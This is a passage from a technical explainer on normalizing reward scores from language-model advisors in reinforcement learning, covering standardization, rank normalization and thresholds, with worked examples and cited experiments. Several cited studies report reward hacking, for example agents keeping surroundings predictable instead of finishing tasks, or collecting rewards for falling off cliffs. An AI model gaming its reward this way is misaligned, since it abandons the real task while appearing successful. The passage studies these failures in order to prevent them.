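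The scores have to be centred before they are summed over the episode. Suppose one attempt lasts 100 steps and another lasts 50, and every step scores 0.7. The totals are 70 and 35, and subtracting their mean leaves +17.5 and −17.5, so the longer attempt still scores higher. Subtracting the mean step score, 0.7, from each step instead gives both attempts a total of zero.

Later processing can also undo the centring. Motif sets low scores to zero after standardizing them. Standardized scores average zero, so replacing the lowest ones with zero makes the average positive. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained only on the advisor's reward stayed alive longer and killed more monsters than agents trained on the game's reward. They describe this as closer to how people play. The advisor's preferences may well explain much of the difference, but a positive average would also favour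 long games.

One can also leave the offset in place and scale the task reward to match. Zhang, Wetzel and colleagues (2019) did this in *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive*, where the added reward was an exploration bonus and the task gave a reward of 1 for success. They divided the bonus by its running standard deviation, kept a running mean $\bar r$ of the result, and estimated the value of an endless stream of bonuses as $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$. They then multiplied the task reward by three times that value. With a mean of 0.7 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward for success would be 210. They had first tried multiplying the bonus by a fixed number, which worked badly because the bonus changed in size during training.

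Subtracting one score from another within the same attempt also removes an offset they share. *ExpRL* (2026) has a language model score partial solutions against a reference solution and tests several ways of turning the scores into advantages. One uses the gain from each step to the next, which cancels a constant offset but adds noise. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gain has twice the noise variance of a single score. Another version subtracts the final score from all the earlier ones and keeps the final score as it is, so an offset counts once instead of once per step.

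### Small spreads turn noise into large rewards

Scaling causes a different problem. Suppose an advisor scores four attempts at a task from 1 to 10, and we standardize within the group:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardized value of the last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7.25 | 0.43 | **1.73** |
| 1, 4, 7, 10 | 5.5 | 3.35 | **1.34** |

The 8 in the first group may be a flicker that would disappear if we repeated the query. It still earns a larger advantage than the 10 in the second group, where the scores span nine points. The three 7s get −0.58 each, so training makes those attempts less likely although they may be just as good. (Some programs compute the standard deviation with $n-1$ in place of $n$, which gives 1.5 and 1.16.)

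When one score in a group of $n$ is higher than the rest, which are all identical, its standardized value is $\sqrt{n-1}$, whether the gap is 0.001 or 5. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses the effect by writing each score as a true value $f_i$ plus noise with variance $\tau^2$. The group's variance is then roughly

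$$\sigma^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true values have a standard deviation of 3, the divisor is 3.04 and the noise shrinks to 0.16. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the divisor is 0.54 and the noise grows to 0.93. The standardized scores have the same total variance in both cases, but about 86% of it is noise in the second.

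Noise can also flip the sign of an advantage. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a judge's inconsistency as a random error in each score's distance from the group mean. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, the error in that distance has standard deviation $\tau\sqrt{1-1/n}$. With the numbers above and a group of four, an attempt that is truly one standard deviation better than average almost always gets an advantage with the right sign when the true spread is 3, but gets the wrong sign about 32% of the time when the true spread is 0.2.

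Dividing by the standard deviation makes the wrong updates as large as the right ones. It doesn't cause these sign errors, since a positive divisor can't change a sign. If we only subtract the mean, a group with tiny differences produces tiny updates, so its errors do little damage. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, derives a lower bound on the squared error of a GRPO update. Other things equal, the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples it.

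Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when the attempts are similar, as they often are early in training. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in training image generators. The scoring models often gave nearly identical scores to images from the same prompt, and standardizing turned the small gaps into large advantages. Scores kept rising during training while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated. Replacing the scores with win rates from comparisons reduced the problem. But this changed the reward itself, and the win rates were still divided by their standard deviation, so we can't tell from this result how much of the damage came from the division.

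*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports a cleaner test that changes only the division. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, trained with scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chatbot test, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the creative writing score on another test from 61.1 to 68.1. On maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, which fits the explanation that noise is the problem. But removing the division also changes the average size of the updates, much as changing the learning rate would, so some of the improvement may have come from that.

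### How standardizing can cancel the coefficient

The nominal coefficient offers less protection than one might expect. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text simulator. An agent got 10 for completing a task, 0 for failing, and a small bonus for correctly predicting what it would see next. A simple rule scored the predictions, so the bonus wasn't a language model's judgment, but the arithmetic applies to any small added reward. If every attempt in a group fails, the outcomes are equal. If nothing else differs much, only the bonuses $b_i$ separate the attempts, and

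$$\hat A_i = \frac{\lambda b_i - \lambda \bar b}{\lambda \sigma_b} = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{\sigma_b}$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ drops out, so a bonus weighted by 0.01 has the same effect as one weighted by 0.1. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three agents ended up succeeding 1% of the time or less. They had learned to keep their surroundings predictable instead of doing the task.

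Removing only the division raised the success rate of agents with the bonus from about zero to 51.6%. Agents with no bonus reached 49.5% with the division and 52.6% without it, so the bonus didn't help in either case.

The comparison closest to a noisy advisor used a random bonus that had the same variance but that the agent could not influence. With the division, success fell to 23.4%, about half the rate of agents with no bonus. Most of these results come from single training runs with a small budget, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between near zero and 50% is hard to attribute to chance.

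Groups with equal outcomes are common in successful training too. In *PAPO* (2026), which studies right-or-wrong rewards, the share of samples in groups where all attempts succeeded or all failed rose from about 40% to 69% during training. The outcome gives no signal in those groups, so if a designer adds an advisor's term and then standardizes the sum, the advisor alone determines the update from them, however small its coefficient.

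### Floors on the divisor and larger reference sets

The constant $\varepsilon$ in the divisor prevents division by zero when all scores are equal. It is usually too small to have any other effect. Wang's software uses 0.000001, which makes no visible difference to a standard deviation of 0.43. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the 8 in the group 7, 7, 7, 8 would get 0.52 and the 10 in the group 1, 4, 7, 10 would get 1.03, so the larger difference would again count for more.

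A floor has to be about as large as the noise to be useful. The designer can estimate the noise by asking the advisor to score the same behaviour several times. The floor is in the advisor's units, so it needs adjusting if a new advisor uses a wider or narrower part of the scale.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a threshold to limit how far min-max scaling stretches scores. If a group's scores lie on both sides of the threshold, they fill the range from 0 to 1. If they all lie above it, they fill only the range from 0.5 to 1, so scores of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95 would become 0.5, 0.7 and 1, which is still a tenfold stretch. Stretching makes sense for exact measures such as the number of typing errors, because the paper notes that one mistake and ten can both score above 0.9. But if a judge's scores vary by 0.05 between identical queries, stretching them this much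 would mostly magnify noise.

Statistics computed from more scores are more stable. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from four of them is typically off by about 40%, and one estimated from 200 by about 5%. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains models for conversations, pools the scores of all turns and attempts in a group and shows that the bias from estimating the statistics shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

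But a larger pool helps only if it contains real differences. In the household tasks, the software pooled up to 200 steps from four attempts. When all four failed, the pool still contained little except the bonus, and its size allowed more extreme values. The largest possible standardized value (computed with $n-1$) is $(n-1)/\sqrt n$, which is 1.5 for four scores and about 14 for 200. Advantages in the failed groups reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, both positive and negative. Increasing the number of attempts per group to 8 or 16 didn't prevent the collapse.

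A common compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by a standard deviation from the whole batch. If the batch consists of the groups 7, 7, 7, 8 and 1, 4, 7, 10, the shared standard deviation of the centred scores is 2.39. The 8 becomes 0.31 and the 10 becomes 1.88, which preserves the ratio between their distances from their group means.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) tested both kinds of scaling on language models that recommend items. The reward for an item was the share of respondents who had named it. When only one recommendation in a group matched a named item, dividing by the group's standard deviation gave it the same advantage whether one respondent out of 40 had named the item or all 40 had. The same would happen if a designer averaged an advisor's yes/no answers over ten queries. A group with averages of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 standardizes to the same values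 as 0, 0, 0 and 1, so much of the benefit of averaging disappears.

In one run with group scaling, a 3-billion-parameter model moved uncontrollably far from its starting point after about 850 steps. With a batch-wide standard deviation, training kept improving. But on a 2-billion-parameter model, with an added control on the length of the recommendations, group scaling was stable and gave better results than batch scaling.

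## Replacing scores by ranks

Standardizing keeps the gaps between scores in proportion, so a gap five times as wide as another stays five times as wide. Rank normalization discards the gaps and keeps only the order. This makes sense if a designer trusts the advisor's scores to show which of two attempts is better, but not by how much.

### From scores to places to values

The procedure has four steps:

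1. Choose the comparison set, meaning the scores that each score competes with. As with standardizing, this can be a fixed collection, recent experience or a group of attempts at one task.
2. Sort the set, so that the best of $n$ scores has place 1 and the worst has place $n$.
3. Give tied scores the average of the places they occupy. In the group 7, 7, 7, 8, the 8 has place 1 and the 7s share places 2, 3 and 4, so each gets 3.
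4. Turn each place $r$ into a value, using one of two common formulas:

$$v_{\text{even}} = 1-\frac{r-1}{n-1} \qquad\qquad v_{\text{normal}} = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{r-0.5}{n}\right)$$

The first spaces the values evenly from 1 down to 0. The second uses quantiles of the standard normal distribution: $\Phi(x)$ is the share of that distribution below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share back into a point. For five made-up scores from a reward model, the results are:

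| Score | Standardized | Place | Evenly spaced | Normal quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 1.79 | 1 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 1.2 | −0.13 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 1.1 | −0.16 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −0.19 | 4 | 0.25 | −0.52 |
| −3.0 | −1.31 | 5 | 0 | −1.28 |

Normal quantiles have wider steps at the ends (0.76) than in the middle (0.52), so they put more weight on separating the best and worst attempts from the rest. This suits scores that cluster around an average.

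If ties were broken arbitrarily instead of by averaging places, the three 7s would get 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and chance would decide which of three equal attempts the agent learns to repeat. But if the learning algorithm standardizes the values afterwards, the averaged places in this group become 1.73 and −0.58, the same values that standardizing the raw scores gave. This happens whenever a set contains only two distinct scores, so ranking a yes/no advisor's labels before standardizing them has no effect on the result.

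### Which errors drop out

Applying a strictly increasing function $g$ to the advisor's scores leaves their ranks unchanged, because $g(s_i) > g(s_j)$ exactly when $s_i > s_j$. The ranks are therefore the same whether the advisor outputs probabilities or their logarithms, and they stay the same if $g$ compresses the scores of all good attempts into the range from 0.90 to 0.95.

If a retrained reward model spreads its scores twice as widely but keeps their order, the ranks stay the same and so does the advisor's influence on the composite reward. With a coefficient of 0.1 and ranks mapped to evenly spaced values spanning a range of 1, the advisor's term always gives the best item in a set 0.1 more than the worst.

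Ranking also reduces the influence of outliers. If the 8.0 in the table were 80, the values in the last two columns would not change. After standardizing, evenly spaced ranks without ties can't exceed $\sqrt{3(n-1)/(n+1)}$. For a set of 200, that limit is 1.72, while a standardized raw score can reach about 14.

The proof requires $g$ to be the same for every item in the set, so it doesn't cover a bias towards long messages. The function $g$ also has to be strictly increasing, because ranking can't separate tied scores.

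### What the gaps were worth

In the table, the reward model gives three nearly equal scores, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, but ranking spreads them over half the range. Ranking also makes the step from 1.2 to 8.0 the same size as the step from 1.1 to 1.2, although it was originally 68 times as wide.

Ranking discards the gaps between scores, which can change which behaviour is best on average. Suppose the five scores are a fixed comparison set, and one behaviour always scores 1.2 while another scores 8.0 half the time and −3.0 the other half. The risky behaviour has the higher average score, 2.5 against 1.2, but the lower average rank, 0.5 against 0.75. Ranking preserves the order of single outcomes, but an agent maximizes an average, so it would now choose the safe behaviour. That is a loss if the 8.0 was accurate, but the agent is better off if the 8.0 came from a reward model's mistake.

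Ranking within a group also gives the top reward to the best attempt even when every attempt is bad. If an agent fails a task in five different ways, the highest-ranked failure gets a 1, the same as the best of five excellent attempts.

### How often noise swaps two places

Take two attempts whose true scores are $d$ apart, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$ to each. The difference between the noisy scores has mean $d$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, so the worse attempt comes out ahead with probability

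$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With $s = 0.5$, two attempts that are 0.5 apart swap ranks 24% of the time, and two that are 2 apart swap ranks 0.2% of the time. Averaging four queries halves the noise and reduces the 24% to 8%.

The first case may be more typical. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to plan trips and write research reports. They had a judge score the same group of attempts repeatedly, and found that the noise in its scores was about as large as the differences between the attempts. As the agents improved, their attempts became more alike and the scores narrowed to a small range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1.

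Near-ties are less of a problem when the noise is redrawn for each scoring. If two attempts compete for values of 1 and 0, the better one's average lead is $1 - 2P(\text{swap})$, which is 0.995 for a gap of 2, 0.52 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.06 for a gap of 0.05. Close attempts therefore get nearly equal rewards on average over many repetitions, although each update is full-sized and often points the wrong way. This averaging doesn't happen with a trained reward model, because it gives the same message the same score every time. If it mistakenly scores one message 0.01 above another, the agent gets the full step in the wrong direction whenever the two are adjacent in rank.

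### A group of rivals or a fixed reference set

Ranking against a fixed reference set keeps some of the absolute quality that ranking within a group discards. The value is then the share of the reference scores that an attempt beats. Suppose the set contains ten scores, 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5:

| | Scores | Rank within the group | Share of references beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad group | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 |
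| Good group | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |

The best attempt in the bad group now gets a lower score than the worst in the good group, and most attempts that were nearly tied get the same score. The gap between two attempts also regains some meaning, because it depends on how many reference scores lie between them. Ranks work less well at the ends of the scale. For example, an agent that beats all ten references gets 1 for every attempt and can learn nothing more from the advisor until the designer adds stronger references.

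The benefit can also disappear in the next step of training if the algorithm standardizes within the group, as GRPO does, because this subtracts the level that the references supplied. The bad group's values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, so the best attempt in a bad group again gets a large advantage. Absolute quality affects the advantage only in algorithms that compare attempts across groups, such as those that subtract a learned estimate of the return.

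The references must also stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues tested one scheme that compares each attempt with an attempt the current agent produces by always choosing its most probable output. This "anchor" improves along with the agent, so beating it is weak evidence of absolute quality.

### Ranks in place of standardized scores

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, changed a single step of GRPO. For each prompt, a language model writes $G$ responses and a reward model scores them. The response in place $r$ then gets the advantage

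$$\hat A = 2 - (r-1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

in place of its standardized score. The best response gets +2 and the worst −2, and with eight responses the neighbours are 0.57 apart. Choi and colleagues argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so their order is more reliable than their gaps. They present the amplification of small differences as an advantage, provided the order is right. By the swap formula, though, small differences are where the order is least reliable.

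They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarize posts, chat and follow instructions, using ordinary GRPO as the baseline. GPT-5 compared the ranked version's summaries and chat responses with the baseline's at equal training steps. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the ranked version won 52% to 61% of the summary comparisons across all checkpoints and temperatures. On chat it won 46% to 59%, with 7 of the 24 results at or below 50%. With the 4-billion-parameter model, its win rate on summaries fell from 54–57% early in training to 49–54% at the end.

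The larger claim is that ranking speeds up training. The ranked version reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps, and at that point GPT-5 rated it about level with the finished GRPO model (50% to 53%). Some of this speed may come from larger updates rather than from ranking. Standardized scores have a mean square of 1, while these ranks have a mean square of $\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$, or 1.71 for eight responses, so the typical advantage is about 31% larger. Choi and colleagues also show that the ranked models moved away from their starting point faster. Many optimizers rescale gradients, which would cancel part of the difference, but larger advantages also weaken the penalty that holds a model near its starting point. A run with the ranks scaled to a mean square of 1 would separate the effect of ranking from the effect of larger updates.

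Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, tested ranks spaced evenly between 0 and 1 on writing tasks. With each of two existing reward models, they trained Qwen3-1.7B once on the raw scores and once on the ranks. Using ranks raised the overall mark on a writing benchmark from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. A reward model they trained to rank several responses at once gave 81.3, so the choice of reward model mattered much more here than the choice between scores and ranks.

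### Rankings built from comparisons

An advisor that compares two attempts gives no scores to sort. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked with generative reward models, which are language models that reason in writing before naming the better of two responses. The usual way to get a number from such a model is to take the probability of its verdict, but after writing out its reasoning, the model assigns nearly all the probability to one verdict. When they trained a similar model to rate single responses, 88% of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

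Two versions of the reward use only the verdicts. In the first, the reward model compares every pair in a group of eight responses, and each response earns 0.1 per win. In the second, it compares each response with eight anchors that a fixed reference model wrote in advance, and the response earns 0.1 for each anchor it beats. The program randomly chooses which response comes first in the prompt. It can also collect eight verdicts per pair and take the majority.

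Verdicts can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Kemeny rule, an old voting method, resolves cycles by choosing the order that contradicts the fewest votes. The program approximates this rule by fixing the order of the pair with the clearest majority first, then the next clearest, and ignoring any verdict that would close a cycle. Without this step, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot test, fell by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

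Wang and colleagues want reward differences to be proportional to differences in quality. Counting wins mostly doesn't achieve this within a group, although they argue that it does. If the verdicts are consistent, the win counts are always 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, whether the responses are far apart or nearly identical in quality. Their argument is stronger for comparisons with the anchors, because more anchors can lie between two responses of very different quality.

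With Llama 3.1 8B as the model in training and an 8-billion reward model, the results were:

| Source of the reward | Training time | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 10.5 hours | 35.8% |
| Wins within the group | 13.2 hours | 38.7% |
| Wins against anchors | 10.6 hours | 39.4% |
| Wins within the group, eight votes | 15.2 hours | 40.0% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 11.8 hours | 41.3% |

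Extra queries alone don't seem to explain the gain. With the smaller reward model and as many queries as the ranking methods, the probability method reached 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, while both kinds of ranking reached about 36%. It is less clear why the anchor version trained faster, since comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons and comparing all pairs in a group of eight takes only 28.

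The number of pairs grows with the square of the group size, so comparing them all takes a lot of compute when each attempt is a long record of searches and tool calls. Zhang and colleagues therefore run a knockout tournament. They first compare each attempt with the anchor to get a rough seeding, then match the strongest seeds against the weakest. They rank attempts eliminated in the same round by their average scores in earlier matches. For eight attempts, this takes 14 comparisons. On travel planning, agents trained with this method beat a reference plan 32.5% of the time, against 32.9% for comparing all 28 pairs and 27.8% for seeding alone.

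In the main experiment, the tournament agents reached 41.8% on travel planning, while agents trained with GRPO on single scores reached 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. We can't attribute all of that difference to ranking, because the tournament's judge read each agent's reasoning and tool calls, while the judge in the GRPO runs saw only the final answer.

### Adding ranks to a separate reward

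Most of these experiments use ranks as the whole reward, but in RRC, models that reason before answering also get 1 for using the required format. With 0.1 per win, the best of eight responses gains at most 0.7 over the worst, so a badly formatted response can't score higher than a well-formatted one. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 10 per win. Performance was stable up to 0.5 and declined above 1, which they attribute to amplified noise. But standardizing would cancel the value per win if wins were the only reward, so the format reward may well contribute to the decline, since a single win worth more than 1 outweighs correct formatting.

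Niu and colleagues come closest to a composite reward. On maths and logic problems, they add a rank bonus to a score for correctness:

$$R = r^{\text{correct}} + \tau\tanh\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{r}-1\right)$$

Here $r$ is the place, $r_{\max}$ is the last place and $\tau$ is 0.1. Correct answers always rank above incorrect ones, and clearly shorter correct answers rank above longer ones, so the reward model only orders answers that these two rules leave unordered. The tanh keeps the bonus below 0.1 but spaces the bonuses unevenly. With eight places, first and second get almost the same bonus (0.1000 and 0.0995), and the largest step is between fourth and fifth.

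A bonus this small can't raise a wrong answer's reward above a right one's, but it alone determines the update when all eight answers are correct. The lower-ranked answers then get negative advantages, so training discourages them even though they are correct. Niu and colleagues limit this effect by keeping a correct answer's advantage at or above −0.001 and an incorrect answer's at or below 0.001. Without these limits, a large $\tau$ lowered accuracy.

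They also ran a control that ranked correct answers above incorrect ones but otherwise ordered them at random. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with random ranks and 38.0% with ranks from their reward model. About 70% of the gain therefore required no judgment of quality beyond correctness. The limits on the advantages probably explain much of that share, because when all the answers in a group are correct, the limits let random ranks encourage some answers while discouraging hardly any.

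For an agent that plays a game, the fixed range of the ranks is the most useful property to carry over, because it limits how much the advisor's term can change the return. A reward model's raw scores have no such limit. If every step earns a value between 0 and 1, the coefficient is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the term can change the return by at most 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, however long the game lasts. A reward of 50 for reaching a goal, as in some of Motif's tasks, is certain to outweigh the advisor's term if the goal is less than about 160 steps away. At greater distances, discounting reduces the 50 to less than 10.

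Ranking within a group is harder to apply to a NetHack agent because it rarely meets the same situation twice, whereas the language models above answer the same prompt eight times. The designer could rank each message within the latest batch of play, but then the same message would earn less as the agent improves, as it does with a running mean. To avoid this, the designer could store the reward model's scores for its training messages as a fixed reference set and reward each new message by the share of those scores it exceeds. This requires no further queries to the language model.

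How often each message appears in that set then determines the gaps between rewards. Suppose a dull message such as "It's solid stone" has the lowest score and makes up 60% of the set. If ties count as half a win, it gets a reward of 0.3, and anything better gets at least 0.6. If the designer keeps only one copy of each message, the dull one gets close to 0 and the next one barely more. Either choice also makes every reward positive, which favours long games. Subtracting 0.5 brings the average reward to about zero only if the agent's messages are about as good as the reference set. As the agent improves, its average reward becomes positive again.

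## Thresholds: rewarding only scores above a cut-off

Thresholding gives no reward to messages that score below a cut-off $c$. Ranking gives a value to every message, including the thousands an agent playing NetHack sees that report nothing of interest. If a reward model gives "It's solid stone" −0.4 and "That door is closed" −0.3, the difference may be only noise in the language model's judgments, but the agent can still raise its total reward by walking into doors instead of rock. A cut-off above both scores removes that difference.

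### Keeping the score or paying a fixed amount

A score that passes the cut-off can either keep its value or earn a fixed amount:

$$r_{\text{keep}} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s \ge c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{fixed}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \ge c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a cut-off of 0, five made-up standardized scores become:

| Standardized score | Kept | Fixed amount |
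|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

Motif uses a score as the reward only when it is above a cut-off. Klissarov and colleagues use this cut-off to reduce the noise from training on an imperfect language model's preferences. According to Zheng and colleagues, the cut-off is a fixed quantile of the scores in Motif's labelled dataset. If that quantile is the median, half of the labelled observations get no reward.

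Errors near the cut-off affect the two forms differently. In the table, an error of 0.2 that raises a score from −0.1 to 0.1 changes the kept reward by 0.1 and the fixed reward by 1. This advantage of keeping the score shrinks as the cut-off rises. With $c = 2$, for example, the kept reward jumps from 0 to 2 at the cut-off.

Either form also changes how much the advisor's term contributes to the composite reward. Suppose the standardized scores follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. Replacing the negative half with zeros reduces the standard deviation to 0.58, and giving the upper half a fixed reward of 1 and the rest 0 reduces it to 0.5. The same coefficient then has half or slightly more of its former effect on the spread of the composite reward. The average reward per step also rises from 0 to 0.40 or 0.5, which favours long episodes. A stricter cut-off weakens this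 effect. If only the top 2% of scores receive a fixed reward of 1, the average is 0.02.

A cut-off at or above the mean also removes every penalty. If a message about a kicked pet scores −2.0 and a message about bumping into a wall scores −0.3, both earn 0, and the advisor's term gives the agent no reason to prefer bumping into the wall. Klissarov and colleagues report that agents trained with Motif were less likely to kill their pets. With such a cut-off, a penalty can't have caused this, so the agents must have spared their pets because other behaviour earned more reward. A designer who wants the advisor to discourage something could also keep scores below a second threshold, say −1.5, but this would make sense only if the advisor is as reliable about bad events as about good ones.

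### ONI: a yes or no for each message

In the main variant of ONI, Zheng and colleagues give a reward of fixed size. They built ONI because Motif needs a large set of game messages before training can begin. Klissarov and colleagues collected Motif's messages from an agent that had trained for a billion steps on the game score, which isn't possible in an environment without such a score.

ONI collects its labels while the agent plays 480 copies of the game on a single machine. New messages go onto a stack, and a language model on a separate machine takes the newest one, labels it "helpful" or "unhelpful" and stores the label in a table. A small classifier trains continuously on the table and outputs the probability that a message is helpful. The agent gets a reward of 1 if this probability is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The games run without waiting for the language model, so the system keeps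 at least 80% of its original speed. Labelling speed doesn't seem to be a bottleneck, because using four graphics processors for the language model instead of one made no significant difference to the agents.

Averaged over five runs, the classifier variant matched Motif on the game score and on reaching the third and fourth dungeon levels, but did somewhat worse at finding the Oracle. Agents with only the environment's reward completely failed the dungeon-level and Oracle tasks. When Zheng and colleagues removed the environment's reward, the classifier variant beat Motif on three of the four measures (experience level, dungeon level, gold, and places explored).

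These tasks don't demand much judgment from the advisor, though. A method with no language model did nearly as well by adding up the vectors of the words in a message and rewarding the message for its similarity to a description of the goal. It failed only when the goals became more complicated. Its agents behaved almost identically whether they were told to collect gold without killing monsters or to kill monsters without collecting gold, while ONI's agents did what each goal described.

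Zheng and colleagues also varied the cut-off and tried using the classifier's probability directly as the reward. Performance on the four tasks hardly changed, though 0.5 was slightly better than the other settings in the runs without an environment reward. They suspect that the cut-off matters so little because the classifier's outputs end up close to 0 or 1. ONI queries the language model only once per message, so the classifier never sees contradictory labels for the same message. If the language model called a message helpful in six queries out of ten, a classifier trained on all ten answers would output about 0.6, and the message would earn a reward with a cut-off of 0.5 but not with 0.7. We can therefore conclude little from this test about cut-offs for an advisor whose scores reflect its uncertainty.

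ONI sets its threshold mostly in the prompt, which instructs the language model to give the positive label only to "extremely helpful" messages and the negative label to unhelpful, neutral and lukewarm ones. A designer who finds too many messages rewarded would have to change that wording, because raising the classifier's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 would do little.

The variant of ONI that learns from comparisons keeps only scores above the mean, much as Motif keeps those above its own cut-off. It brought no significant gain over the yes/no labels and was more fragile. When Zheng and colleagues removed duplicate messages before choosing pairs to compare, the agents failed to learn. Without duplicates, the blank message, which the agent sees constantly, appeared in as few comparisons as any rare message among the roughly 70,000 distinct ones. Its score was therefore probably unreliable, and if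 a blank message wrongly scores above the cut-off, the agent receives reward for doing nothing.

### Why rare successes need a strict cut-off

How many of the rewards are correct depends on how common the rewarded behaviour is. Let $\pi$ be the share of states that deserve a reward, $d$ the share of those that the advisor detects, and $f$ the share of undeserving states that it rewards by mistake (the false-alarm rate). The share of rewards that are correct, called the precision, is

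$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 2% of states deserve a reward, and compare a lenient and a strict cut-off over 1,000 states:

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Correct rewards (of 20 deserved) | 18 | 12 |
| False positive rewards (980 undeserving states) | 49 | 4.9 |
| Precision | **27%** | **71%** |

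Nearly three quarters of the rewards given under the lenient cut-off go to behaviour that didn't deserve them, even though each of its rates looks good on its own. The strict cut-off misses six more deserving states but avoids 44 false positives.

What the agent learns depends on how long deserving states take to reach, as well as on precision. Even with the lenient cut-off, a deserving state gives an average reward of 0.9 and an undeserving one 0.05, so the agent still has a reason to prefer the deserving state. But it can visit undeserving states at every step, while reaching a deserving one may take a long time. Ignoring discounting, one success gives as much reward as 18 steps of wandering under the lenient cut-off (0.9/0.05) and 120 steps under the strict one (0.6/0.005). If a success takes 50 steps to reach, wandering therefore gives more reward than seeking the success under the lenient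 cut-off, and less under the strict one.

This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random. An agent can earn more reward than it would by wandering if it finds a state that the reward model always overrates.

If half of the judged cases deserve a reward, as might happen when an advisor judges whole attempts by a competent robot, the lenient cut-off has 95% precision. So a cut-off that works well for whole attempts may be far too lenient for single steps.

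### False positives against misses

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined how the two kinds of error affect an agent. Their advisor is CLIP, trained further on expert play, rather than a language model that answers questions. Its score is the similarity between the embeddings of an instruction and of what the agent did. An expert writes a list of instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder", and a pointer marks the one the agent should be following. The single-frame scorer, Pixl2R, compares that instruction with the latest image. The multi-frame scorer, a variant of an earlier method called ELLM, compares it with a sequence of recent images.

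In the original form of both methods, the agent collects rewards for an instruction until they add up to 2, and then the pointer moves to the next instruction. False positives therefore reward the wrong behaviour and, once enough of them have accumulated, move the pointer past an instruction that the agent never carried out.

Huang and colleagues first tested how easily CLIP gives high scores to behaviour that doesn't match the instruction. They played recordings backwards, changed "do" to "do not" in instructions, and joined two instructions while showing only half of the matching behaviour. Scores stayed high in all these cases. They attribute this to CLIP's insensitivity to order and to different instructions sharing most of their words, such as "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". In Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult platform game, agents collected rewards across large parts of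 the map and even for falling off cliffs.

This happened even when the scores did well on test data. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, their precision was 98%, yet agents that used them did much worse than agents without them. Huang and colleagues attribute such failures to situations unlike the training data. Base rates probably contribute too, since matching pairs are likely to be far more common in a test set than in an untrained agent's play.

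#### The theoretical argument

Their theory treats the advisor's score as an estimate $h(s)$ of the reward that the agent can still collect from state $s$ onwards. The true figure under the best possible policy is $V^*(s)$. Earlier work on such estimates had derived an upper bound on the harm from a wrong one:

$$\text{Bias} \le (1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\right]\right)$$

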